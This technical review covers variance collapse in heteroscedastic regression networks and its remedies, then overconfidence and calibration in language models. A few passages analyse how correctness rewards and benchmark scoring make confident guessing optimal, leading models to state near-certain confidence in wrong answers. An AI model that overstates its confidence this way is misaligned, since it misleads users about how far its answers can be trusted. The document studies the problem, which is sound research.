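Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard for the mean. They call a mean-variance network faithful if its mean is at least as accurate as that of the same network without the variance output. They achieve this by changing the gradients in two ways:

1. They multiply the gradient for the mean by σ², which leaves μ − y, the gradient of squared error.
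2. They stop the gradient for the variance from reaching the layers that both outputs share, so it trains only the variance head.

Together, these changes guarantee that the shared layers and the mean output get exactly the same updates as in squared-error training, given the same starting weights and random choices. A large predicted variance therefore cannot reduce any region's influence on those updates. The changes also add nothing new to tune.

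Stirn and colleagues tested the method on eleven UCI data sets, with all targets standardised to variance 1. The table shows held-out results for five of them. The NLL includes the constant ½ log 2π for each target, and the last columns compare it with the NLL from a fixed variance of 1 for every prediction.

| Data set | RMSE, plain NLL | RMSE, β = 0.5 | RMSE, faithful | NLL, fixed variance of 1 | NLL, plain | NLL, β = 0.5 | NLL, faithful |
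|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.304 | 0.97 | 2.04 | 12 | 17.4 |
| Concrete | 0.315 | 0.269 | 0.265 | 0.95 | 2.24 | 59.8 | 2.81 |
| Naval | 0.533 | 0.159 | 0.025 | 1.84 | −3.23 | −1.85 | −6.63 |
| Superconductivity | 0.388 | 0.327 | 0.326 | 0.97 | 10 | 23.7 | 0.29 |
| Yacht | 0.657 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.92 | 0.77 | −2.29 | −1.33 |

The means are much better than under the plain NLL, especially on Naval and Yacht, but the variances are less convincing. On Boston and Concrete, the faithful network had a worse NLL than a fixed variance of 1, which is a very crude estimate when the typical error is about 0.3. Variances that are far too small would explain this, so collapse was probably already present in the original experiments.

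Stirn and colleagues nevertheless count the faithful method as best or tied for best on likelihood on all eleven data sets. Their count excludes the fixed variance and any method whose means were significantly less accurate than those from squared-error training. Their statistical test also compares whole distributions of log-likelihoods, so a few catastrophic predictions may hardly affect it, even though they dominate the average log-likelihood.

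As the paper acknowledges, the guarantee also means that a faithful mean can never be more accurate than the mean from squared-error training, so the network loses the benefit of giving more weight to precise observations. In experiments predicting how well the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas13 suppresses genes, β-NLL sometimes predicted the mean more accurately. The variance head must also use features learned only for predicting the mean, which may lack information needed to predict the variance.

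The 2026 paper *CAAL* keeps the first change and drops the second. It trains the mean with squared error and the variance with the NLL, using a stop-gradient on the mean inside the residual, but it lets the variance gradient reach the shared layers. Stirn and colleagues had tested this variant separately in 2022, with a different relative weight on the two terms. The variant's mean was not among the best on any of their eleven UCI data sets, and its error on Naval was 0.207, eight times the faithful network's. Its calibration was often better, though, which suggests that the variance benefits from influencing the shared features.

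Faithful regression does not change how the variance responds to small residuals. Its variance head still minimises the ordinary NLL, so the variance at an exactly fitted point can shrink as fast as it does in standard joint training.

### Natural parameters and Bayesian regularisation

In 2023, Immer, Palumbo and colleagues, in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, proposed changing the outputs instead of the weighting. The network predicts the natural parameters, η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²), and the gradients of the NLL become

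∂NLL/∂η₁ = μ − y

∂NLL/∂η₂ = μ² + σ² − y².

Neither gradient is divided by σ², so a tiny variance no longer produces an enormous gradient, and a large variance no longer weakens the training signal from badly fitted points.

The singularity remains, but how fast the variance falls depends on how the network produces η₂. If training updates η₂ directly and the network fits a target of zero exactly, the variance takes about 2,500 units of time to fall from 1 to 0.01. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) instead sets η₂ = −½ exp(f₂), where f₂ is the network's raw output. This makes f₂ equal to −log σ², so the time drops back to 9.2 units.

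That choice helps with regularisation. A Gaussian prior centred on zero makes weights near zero most probable. In a single-layer network, such weights give a raw output near zero and therefore a variance near 1, which is a sensible default for standardised targets.

Immer and colleagues combine natural parameters with Bayesian regularisation, so the prior matters as much as the change of outputs. A prior on the weights acts like the penalty on log σ² discussed above. It counters collapse to the same limited extent, because it is a single fixed term while the likelihood has a term for every data point. With 1,000 exactly fitted points that share one log-variance and a standard Gaussian prior on it, the variance would fall to exp(−500). The prior must become tighter to have much effect on a large data set that the network interpolates.

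Jordahn and colleagues tested networks that output natural parameters, using ordinary weight decay, and still saw collapse. Changing the outputs is therefore not enough to prevent it, but this experiment left out the Bayesian regularisation that is part of the full method.

### Alternating between the mean and the variance

Skafte, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) combined four changes, which Stirn and Knowles describe in *Variational Variance*:

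1. The first half of training fits only the mean. The second half alternates between the mean and the variance every few batches, always holding one of them fixed.
2. Each training batch includes the nearest neighbours of its points, because a single isolated target is too little evidence for estimating a variance.
3. A Student-t distribution replaces the Gaussian.
4. The final variance is a weighted average of the network's estimate and a larger preset value, with weights that the network learns. This is meant to raise the variance where data are scarce.

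When the changes were tested individually, the neighbours and the Student-t distribution helped most. The fourth change addresses the variance far from the data, which a new loss on the training points would not determine.

The method, often called split training, trains the mean and variance outputs separately but on the same data, so the variance is still fitted to residuals that training has already shrunk. Using neighbours averages several residuals, but if all of them are close to zero, their average is too. Stirn and Knowles point out that for images and other inputs with many dimensions, the nearest neighbours may not be similar in any useful sense.

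### A prior on each variance

A prior on the variance at each point can remove the singularity. The inverse-gamma distribution, a common choice, has a density proportional to (σ²)^(−a−1) exp(−b/σ²) with positive constants a and b. Adding its negative logarithm to the NLL of a single point gives

(a + 3/2) log σ² + (b + r²/2)/σ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the most probable variance,

σ² = (b + r²/2)/(a + 3/2).

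At r = 0 this equals b/(a + 3/2) instead of zero. For a = 1 and b = 0.25, the variance is 0.1 at an exactly fitted point and 0.3 where the residual is 1, compared with 0 and 1 without the prior. The prior also reduces large variances, which makes it harder for the network to offset a bad fit by predicting a high variance.

The limit depends on whether the prior describes the variance or the precision, 1/σ². If the same prior is expressed for the precision, the variance at r = 0 is b/(a − ½), provided a > ½. In the example, that is 0.5 instead of 0.1. Both limits are positive, but they differ too much for either to be trusted much as an estimate of the noise.

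Stirn and Knowles put the prior on the precision and have the network predict a gamma distribution for it, with parameters α(x) and β(x). Training maximises the average log-likelihood under that distribution minus its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. With a fixed gamma prior, the divergence contains a term that grows in proportion to the expected precision. The log-likelihood at an exactly fitted point grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so the penalty eventually outgrows it and the variance stops shrinking.

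The penalty also keeps the same weight relative to the likelihood as the data set grows, because each data point adds one likelihood term and one divergence term.

But a fixed prior can keep the variance too large. VBEM, one version of the method in *Variational Variance*, uses a mixture of gamma distributions with fixed parameters as its prior. In the comparison by Seitzer and colleagues, VBEM had an NLL of −8.05 on Naval, where the noise is tiny, which is worse than the −12.46 from training with the plain NLL. On ObjectSlide, it had the most accurate mean of all methods but the worst likelihood of those that trained successfully. A prior that rules out very small variances would explain both results.

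When VBEM learned the parameters of its prior during training, the NLL on Naval improved to −13.10. But a learned prior can fail to prevent the collapse, because if the predicted precisions all rise together, the prior can move with them and keep the divergence small. The same can happen with the VAMP priors in that paper, which consist of the network's own predicted distributions at selected inputs.

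Seitzer and colleagues also found these methods harder to implement than β-NLL, which changes only the loss, and one of the methods roughly doubled the training time.

### Student-t likelihoods, floors and the CRPS

A Student-t distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so it treats large errors as less surprising. For a scale s and ν degrees of freedom, which control how heavy the tails are, its negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

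log s + ((ν + 1)/2) · log(1 + r²/(νs²)).

A Student-t likelihood with a free scale s still has the singularity. When the residual r is zero, the negative log-likelihood depends on s only through log s, which falls without limit as s approaches zero. For any other single residual, the best scale is s = |r|, the same as for a Gaussian.

A Student-t likelihood reduces the penalty for overconfidence. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 and an error of 1.41 on new data, the Gaussian NLL is 97.7. With a Student-t distribution of the same scale and four degrees of freedom, the loss is 7.5. Consistent with this, in the comparison by Seitzer and colleagues on the UCI data, the Student-t method had the best or tied likelihood on ten of twelve data sets, but its mean predictions were best or tied on only five, the same number as the plain Gaussian. A better likelihood with this method is therefore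 weak evidence that the predicted scale is right.

A hard floor on the variance removes the singularity, but it keeps the variances realistic only if it is close to the noise level, which is usually unknown and may differ between inputs. On standardised targets, the floor of 10⁻⁶ that Sluijterman and colleagues used still allows a standard deviation of 0.001.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is another proper scoring rule, which measures the squared distance between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the observed target. For a Gaussian prediction, its gradient for the mean always lies between −1 and 1, so small variances cannot make that gradient explode. The score cannot fall below zero, so the reward for collapsing the variance is finite. Some reward remains, however, because the best standard deviation for a single residual r is about 1.2|r|, which goes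 to zero with the residual.

### Ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several mean-variance networks that start from different random weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method in 2017. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) interprets it as a crude approximation to Bayesian inference, which would average over all plausible networks instead of a handful. For M networks with means μ₁ to μ_M, whose average is μ̄, the total variance is

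(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The first term is the average predicted variance. The second is the disagreement between the means, which estimates the model's ignorance.

Suppose that five networks predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.3 and 10.4 for a target whose noise has variance 1. The variance between their predictions, which measures their disagreement, is 0.052. If each network predicts the correct noise variance, the ensemble's total variance is 1.052. If all five predicted noise variances have collapsed to 0.01, the total is 0.062, most of which is disagreement. The ensemble's 95% interval then extends about 0.5 to either side of its mean, but the noise alone requires 1.96.

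Disagreement between ensemble members cannot replace the missing noise estimate. Members trained on the same data have the same noisy targets, so if they all interpolate those targets, they agree at the training inputs. Elsewhere, their disagreement reflects how differently they fill the gaps between data points, which can be useful for unfamiliar inputs.

Ensembles don't reliably prevent inflation either, because each member trained with the NLL can have the same problem. Stirn and colleagues therefore applied their two gradient changes to the members of an ensemble and reported substantial improvements.

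*Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (2025) trains a variance network for the noise together with a Bayesian neural network for the mean and its uncertainty. The paper reports that this separates the noise from epistemic uncertainty and improves the mean estimate. Whether it prevents collapse depends on how closely the Bayesian network fits the training data, because the variance estimate is still based on that network's residuals.

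### The remedies compared

Most of these methods protect the mean, but this did not keep the variance from collapsing in 2026 tests by Jordahn and colleagues. With both β-NLL and faithful regression, the variance collapsed on the face photographs and on nine of the ten molecular properties tested. Floors, fixed priors and sufficiently strong penalties can stop the variance from vanishing, but someone has to choose the level at which it stops shrinking. Once a network fits its training targets exactly, the residuals contain no information about that level, so it has to be chosen using held-out data or prior knowledge of the noise.

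| Remedy | Failure targeted | Extra tuning | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Inflation | Length of the warm-up | The variance still learns from training residuals |
| Separate penalties | Inflation, and collapse in part | Two penalty strengths | A weak variance penalty allows collapse; a strong one hides real differences in noise |
| β-NLL | Inflation | β | Slower collapse; sometimes a worse likelihood |
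| Faithful regression | Inflation | None | Collapse; shared features may not suit the variance |
| Natural parameters with a prior | Inflation and unstable training | Strength of the prior | A prior on the weights fades as the data set grows |
| Split training | Inflation, and small variances far from the data | Training schedule, number of neighbours, preset variance | Training residuals; neighbours mean little in high dimensions |
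| Fixed prior on each variance | Both | Parameters of the prior | Variances too large where the noise is tiny |
| Student-t likelihood | High cost of large errors | Degrees of freedom, unless learned | The scale can still collapse |
| Variance floor | Collapse | Height of the floor | Requires knowledge of the noise level |
| CRPS | Exploding gradients | None | The best variance still shrinks with the residual |
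| Deep ensemble | Missing model uncertainty | Number of networks | All members can collapse together |

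## Do token probabilities in language models collapse in the same way?

Token probabilities collapse in only partly the same way. A language model can become almost certain of answers that are often wrong, but its usual training loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the Gaussian NLL has no lower limit.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

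p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in a large collection of text. Most classifiers use the same loss, called cross-entropy or log loss.

### A loss that stops at zero

A token's probability cannot exceed 1, so its loss, −log p, cannot fall below 0. At p = 0.99 the loss is 0.010, so greater confidence can lower it by at most 0.010. A mean-variance network that fits a target exactly can lower its loss without limit by shrinking the predicted variance toward zero.

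A language model also has no separate output for its uncertainty. The same logits determine which answer it favours and how strongly. Jordahn and colleagues argue that this ties a classifier's confidence to the smoothness of the network. With two classes, the classifier outputs one number z(x), and the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). On the decision boundary z is zero and the probability is 0.5. If z changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, then at distance r from the boundary the confidence is at most

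1/(1 + exp(−Lr)).

For L = 2 and r = 0.5, the limit is 0.73. A smooth classifier must therefore be uncertain in some region between the two classes.

A mean-variance network, by contrast, can be smooth and still predict the same tiny standard deviation at every input. Jordahn and colleagues conclude that networks with separate outputs for location and scale are especially vulnerable when their features lose information about the inputs, because the predicted uncertainty need not rise.

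The limit on a classifier's confidence is useful only if L stays small, and the log loss does not keep it small. With L = 20, the limit at the same distance is 0.99995. The argument is weaker still for language models because their inputs are discrete. Changing one word of a prompt can move the input a long way, so the model may never process anything close to the boundary.

### Growing logits

Overconfidence in a classifier can start the same way as variance collapse, with a model that fits its training data better than new data. Suppose a classifier gets every training question right, and the logit of the right answer exceeds that of the only alternative by a margin of 1. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant c changes none of the answers, but the training loss, log(1 + exp(−c)), keeps falling as c grows. Suppose also that on new questions the margins are the same size but only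 80% of the answers are right.

| Scale c | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.51 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2.0 |
| 100 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 20 |

The test loss is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy, 0.80. Raising the scale from there to 10 lowers the training loss by only 0.22 and quadruples the test loss. The damage is still milder than in regression. A tenfold increase in the logits multiplies the loss on a wrong answer by about ten, while a tenfold decrease in σ multiplies the loss on an unexpected error by a hundred.

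The growth also slows. If gradient flow acts directly on c, then dc/dt = 1/(1 + exp(c)), and c takes about 150 units of time to go from 1 to 5 but about 22,000 to go from 1 to 10. By contrast, the logarithm of a collapsing variance falls at a constant rate when the variance is parameterized with an exponential output. In a real network the logits depend on products of many weights and can grow faster, but the gradient still vanishes as the confidence approaches 1.

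The usual fix is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) made standard for classifiers. It divides all logits by one constant T, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out data. In the example, at a scale of 10, the best T is 7.2, which brings the confidence back to 0.80. Like variance rescaling, temperature scaling uses one constant fitted after training to correct the overall scale without changing the predictions.

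Unlike variance rescaling, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a model gives its top answer to one question a probability of 0.60 and spreads the rest evenly over 40 alternatives. On another question, it gives one answer 0.55 and its only rival 0.45. At T = 2, the first confidence falls to 0.16 and the second only to 0.53.

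### Why pretrained models can be well calibrated

Logits grow too large when a model gets answers right in training that it would get wrong on new data. This rarely happens in pretraining, because the model trains on most passages only once or a few times. The first time through, it predicts a passage about as well as any other new text, so overconfidence raises the training loss as much as it would the test loss. A model fine-tuned for many passes over a small data set lacks this protection.

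Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base their explanation on easy improvements. If a model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, it could lower that probability to 60% whenever the case comes up. Its expected loss would fall by

0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) = 0.023

per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its test loss. The further claim that pretraining finds such improvements is a conjecture with partial proofs. It requires the adjustment to be easy to learn, which in turn requires that the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed before it writes the first token.

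To test this on whole answers, they sampled 50 responses per question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all pretrained models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

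Models became poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems. The theory allows for this, because a model usually cannot predict its answer before working through the problem. On grade-school problems, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-on modules to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict this way tended to be better calibrated.

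Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured calibration token by token on 96 recent web texts. The expected calibration error for the most probable next token was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for ten Pythia models and between 0.6 and 1.3 points for 13 Qwen models, all pretrained only. Fitting a temperature on separate texts, the correction that Guo and colleagues recommended for classifiers, did not lower any model's loss by more than about 0.0004 bits per byte, out of a total of roughly one bit. More flexible corrections of the whole distribution reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that these small gains do not prove that the remaining error is small, because a better correction might reduce the loss further.

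These measurements cover predictions of the next token in human-written text. When a model continues its own text, the errors accumulate. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares each model's log loss on human text with its entropy, the average of −log p over text that the model generates. For a calibrated model, the two are equal. When pretrained models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens, their entropy rose further and further above their log loss.

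This is underconfidence, the opposite of collapse. A plausible cause is that the model occasionally generates a rare token, which then becomes part of its input and makes everything after it less predictable. The fitted trends imply that making a model ten times larger reduces the error by only about 11% for ordinary text, but by about half for code.

### Rewards make certainty optimal

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, which still uses the log loss, and then often apply reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Many versions add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this phase. For one prompt, the objective is

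Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the probability of response y, r(y) is its reward, and the second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the best policy:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose that the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, that the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and that β = 0.1. The first answer's odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e¹⁰, or about 33,000 to 1, so its probability becomes 0.99997. If the second answer's reward were higher by 1 instead, its probability would become 0.99993. The small β acts like a large logit scale, so the reference model's uncertainty has almost no effect on either result.

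Near-certainty would be justified if the model could always tell which answer earns the reward. Suppose instead that it cannot distinguish between questions in some group, and that the first answer is right for 60% of them. The log loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward at probability p is

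0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest at p = 1. A reward for correctness is therefore not a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities. The KL penalty only softens the effect. The average reward gap here is 0.2, and with β = 0.1 the best probability is 0.92 for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related incentive in benchmarks. Most give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

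Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) note in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* that omitting the penalty has become common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on checking the answer against a known solution. Without a term that rewards entropy, a policy earns the full reward as long as it gives wrong responses no probability. If ten different solutions are correct, it can divide its probability among them in any way. An optimal policy can therefore still produce diverse solutions in principle, although it can't remain uncertain about the final answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) overstate the effect in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they claim that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response.

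The popular algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) partly limits the push toward certainty. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and weights each one by how far its reward lies from the group's average, in standard deviations. When all responses are right, their rewards are equal and the prompt contributes no update. With eight responses per prompt, this happens 43% of the time if the model is right with probability 0.9, and 92% of the time at 0.99. The push therefore fades only after most of the uncertainty has gone.

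### Calibration before and after post-training

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured confidence using the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. They tested the tuned models with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant.

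| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
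| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with tuning and to 0.22 with the template, even though accuracy improved. The small Gemma model shows how far saturation can go. It answered 42% of the questions wrongly and had a calibration error of 0.42, which is what one would expect from a model that gives nearly every chosen answer a probability of 1. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but errors this large fit the chosen answer alone much better.)

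These tuned models went through several kinds of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to isolating it by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained model and the version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of responses that raters preferred. This result is consistent with log loss and rewards affecting calibration differently, but it comes from only one family of models.

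Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed a model a question with an answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability of the token "true". When the answer appeared in the assistant's message instead of the user's, this probability was on average 16 percentage points higher, and the calibration error was 0.10 higher. For GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, the probability was 8 points higher. A tendency to agree with the user would have produced the opposite result. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining. The confidence remains inconsistent, however, because the values for four mutually exclusive answers still added up to well over 100%.

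### Confidence after a chain of reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly. They trained Qwen3 models on 500 labelled examples per task, either by fine-tuning on the correct answers or by GRPO, and measured confidence as the probability of the token containing the final decision. The table gives the error rate and ECE of the 8-billion-parameter model in percent. The first two test sets contain commonsense questions, and in the others the model judges whether a prompt is safe.

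| Test set | Before: error rate, ECE | Fine-tuned: error rate, ECE | GRPO: error rate, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 19.5, 16.8 | 18.7, 6.0 | 16.2, 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 8.4, 7.2 | 8.2, 4.3 | 5.6, 4.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 18.2, 17.3 | 11.9, 3.9 | 11.2, 10.7 |
| XSTest | 16.4, 15.5 | 13.2, 6.8 | 13.8, 13.5 |

GRPO lowered the ECE everywhere, mainly because the model made fewer mistakes. The ECE was close to the error rate both before and after GRPO, as it must be when the confidence is always near 1. The paper calls the starting models base models, but they seem to have had post-training already, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning did not remove overconfidence, but not that it caused it.

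Part of the explanation is that the GRPO models reasoned before giving their decision, while the fine-tuned models gave it immediately. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that after a chain of reasoning, the decision token only states a conclusion already reached in the preceding text. For example, a model might reason through the same question ten times and conclude "safe" six times and "unsafe" four times, each time with a final-token probability of 0.99. The uncertainty is in which reasoning the model produces, and the final token's probability does not reflect it. Yaldiz and colleagues also sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models to check whether reinforcement learning could have favoured better calibrated reasoning, and found no calibrated responses to reinforce.

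Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, with its extended reasoning mode off, and tracked its confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition as training progressed. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so confidence could differ less between right and wrong answers. The part of the calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362. It is unclear exactly what these confidence values measure, because the paper defines confidence as the product of all token probabilities, and a 500-token solution with an average token probability of 0.99 would have a product below 0.01.

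Whole texts lose variety in the same way. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers a model's entropy and raises its log loss on human text, much as sampling at a lower temperature does. In the largest models, the entropy ended up too low. In long generations, the drop in entropy partly corrects the excess entropy of pretrained models, which helps explain why tuned models can write long, coherent answers. However, tuned models cover less of the range of human text.

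Reinforcement learning does not always harm calibration; the effect depends on the reward. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports better calibration, without a loss of accuracy, from a reward based on how clearly the model's token probabilities favour its answer over the alternatives. Yaldiz and colleagues added a term that directly adjusts the probability of the decision token. This reduced ECE by up to nine points and kept accuracy at about the level of ordinary GRPO.

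### When a language model predicts numbers

None of these studies trained a language model to predict a mean and a variance from noisy data, so they provide no direct evidence of how often the variance collapses in such models. But a language model with added outputs for μ and σ², trained with the Gaussian NLL, is a mean-variance network. Its loss is again unbounded, so its variance could collapse too.

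A model that writes numbers as ordinary tokens still has a loss that is bounded below. If it writes values to two decimal places, it can at most put all its probability on one value. Spread over an interval of width 0.01, that probability corresponds to a density of 100, the same as the peak of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.004. The number of decimals therefore acts like a floor on the variance, but as with any such floor, the model can still be far too confident. With enough passes over a small data set, it could memorise each noisy target and give the recorded digits a probability close to 1.

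*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) is the closest to the literal case. It fine-tunes 12 models on prompts that ask for samples from a stated mathematical distribution, and compares training on a single number drawn from the distribution with training on the correct probability of every possible next token. For example, if the prompt asks for a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 20 and the model writes one digit per token, the first digit should be 1 with probability 11/20, because 1 and 10 to 19 all begin with 1. After that 1, the number should end with probability 1/11.

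A model trained on a single sampled number can lower its loss by memorising the number and becoming certain of it, which doesn't work when the target is the full set of probabilities. Even so, training on either kind of target substantially improved sampling from families of distributions that were absent from training. When asked for open-ended random output, the fine-tuned models also used ten to a hundred times as many different first tokens as before.

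## Does the confidence that language models state in words collapse?

The confidence that small language models state in words often collapses. When a user asks a model to add a percentage to its answer, the model generates this verbalised confidence as text, separate from the token probabilities behind the answer. In the typical failure, called confidence saturation, the model gives one of a few high values to nearly every answer, right or wrong.

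### Seven small models

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, preregistered predictions and then asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no further guidance. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence on 91.7% of the trials with a readable confidence. This rate was 72.4% for one model and above 87% for the other six. Yet the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never stated a confidence below 50%.

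The AUROC of the stated confidences ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so the few answers below the ceiling were wrong more often than the rest. But so few answers can't raise the AUROC much. Suppose a model gets 30% of the questions wrong and states a lower confidence on only 3% of all questions. Even if every one of those answers is wrong, its AUROC is 0.55, because most comparisons between a right and a wrong answer are ties.

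Asking for confidence in words worked no better than asking for it in numbers. When the prompt offered ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. This may be entirely because the prompt told the models to classify their confidence but didn't tell them to answer the question first.

The study tested only small, compressed models, on one kind of question and with a minimal prompt. It also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so can make confidence look more concentrated than it is. For example, a model that gives "95" a probability of 0.6 and "70" a probability of 0.4 will print "95" every time.

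Cacioli argues that the models still carried information about their certainty. Confidence averaged over the models was lower on harder questions, with a rank correlation of 0.50. This average pools the rare departures from the ceiling across seven models, so it reveals little about what any one of them could have reported. A later experiment with Gemma 3 4B, in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), provides better evidence. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its first-token probabilities and 0.837 for a linear classifier trained on its internal activations, at the best of six positions. The classifier learned from labelled answers, so its score shows that the information was present but doesn't show that the model could put it into words.

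### Larger models

Saturation also occurs in at least one frontier model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question answering by AI agents and found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90% and 100% for almost all its answers. In the buried-evidence condition, 118 answers fell in that range. Their average stated confidence was 98.4%, but 81.4% of them were right. Of five answers with a confidence between 60% and 89%, only one was right. As in the small models, the lower values were informative but rare. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence over more of the scale.

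The same GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average at detecting AI-generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares models from June and July 2026. Most June models were overconfident, Llama 4 Maverick by 29 percentage points, while the average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol in July differed from its accuracy by 0.1 points. Higher accuracy alone can explain part of such an improvement, since a model that always states 90% confidence becomes calibrated once it is right 90% of the time. But the July models' confidence also separated right from wrong answers better than that of any June model.

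*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports accuracy, Brier score and ECE for a range of commercial models. One can compare each Brier score with p(1 − p), the score that a model with accuracy p would get if it stated confidence p for every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
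| GPT-5 (standard) | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three models did much better than a constant confidence would have, so their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Flash-Lite did far worse, even though it belongs to a newer generation than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Stated probabilities retain some ranking information on very hard problems too. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which is respectable given that the selection had already excluded conjectures rated below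 50%.

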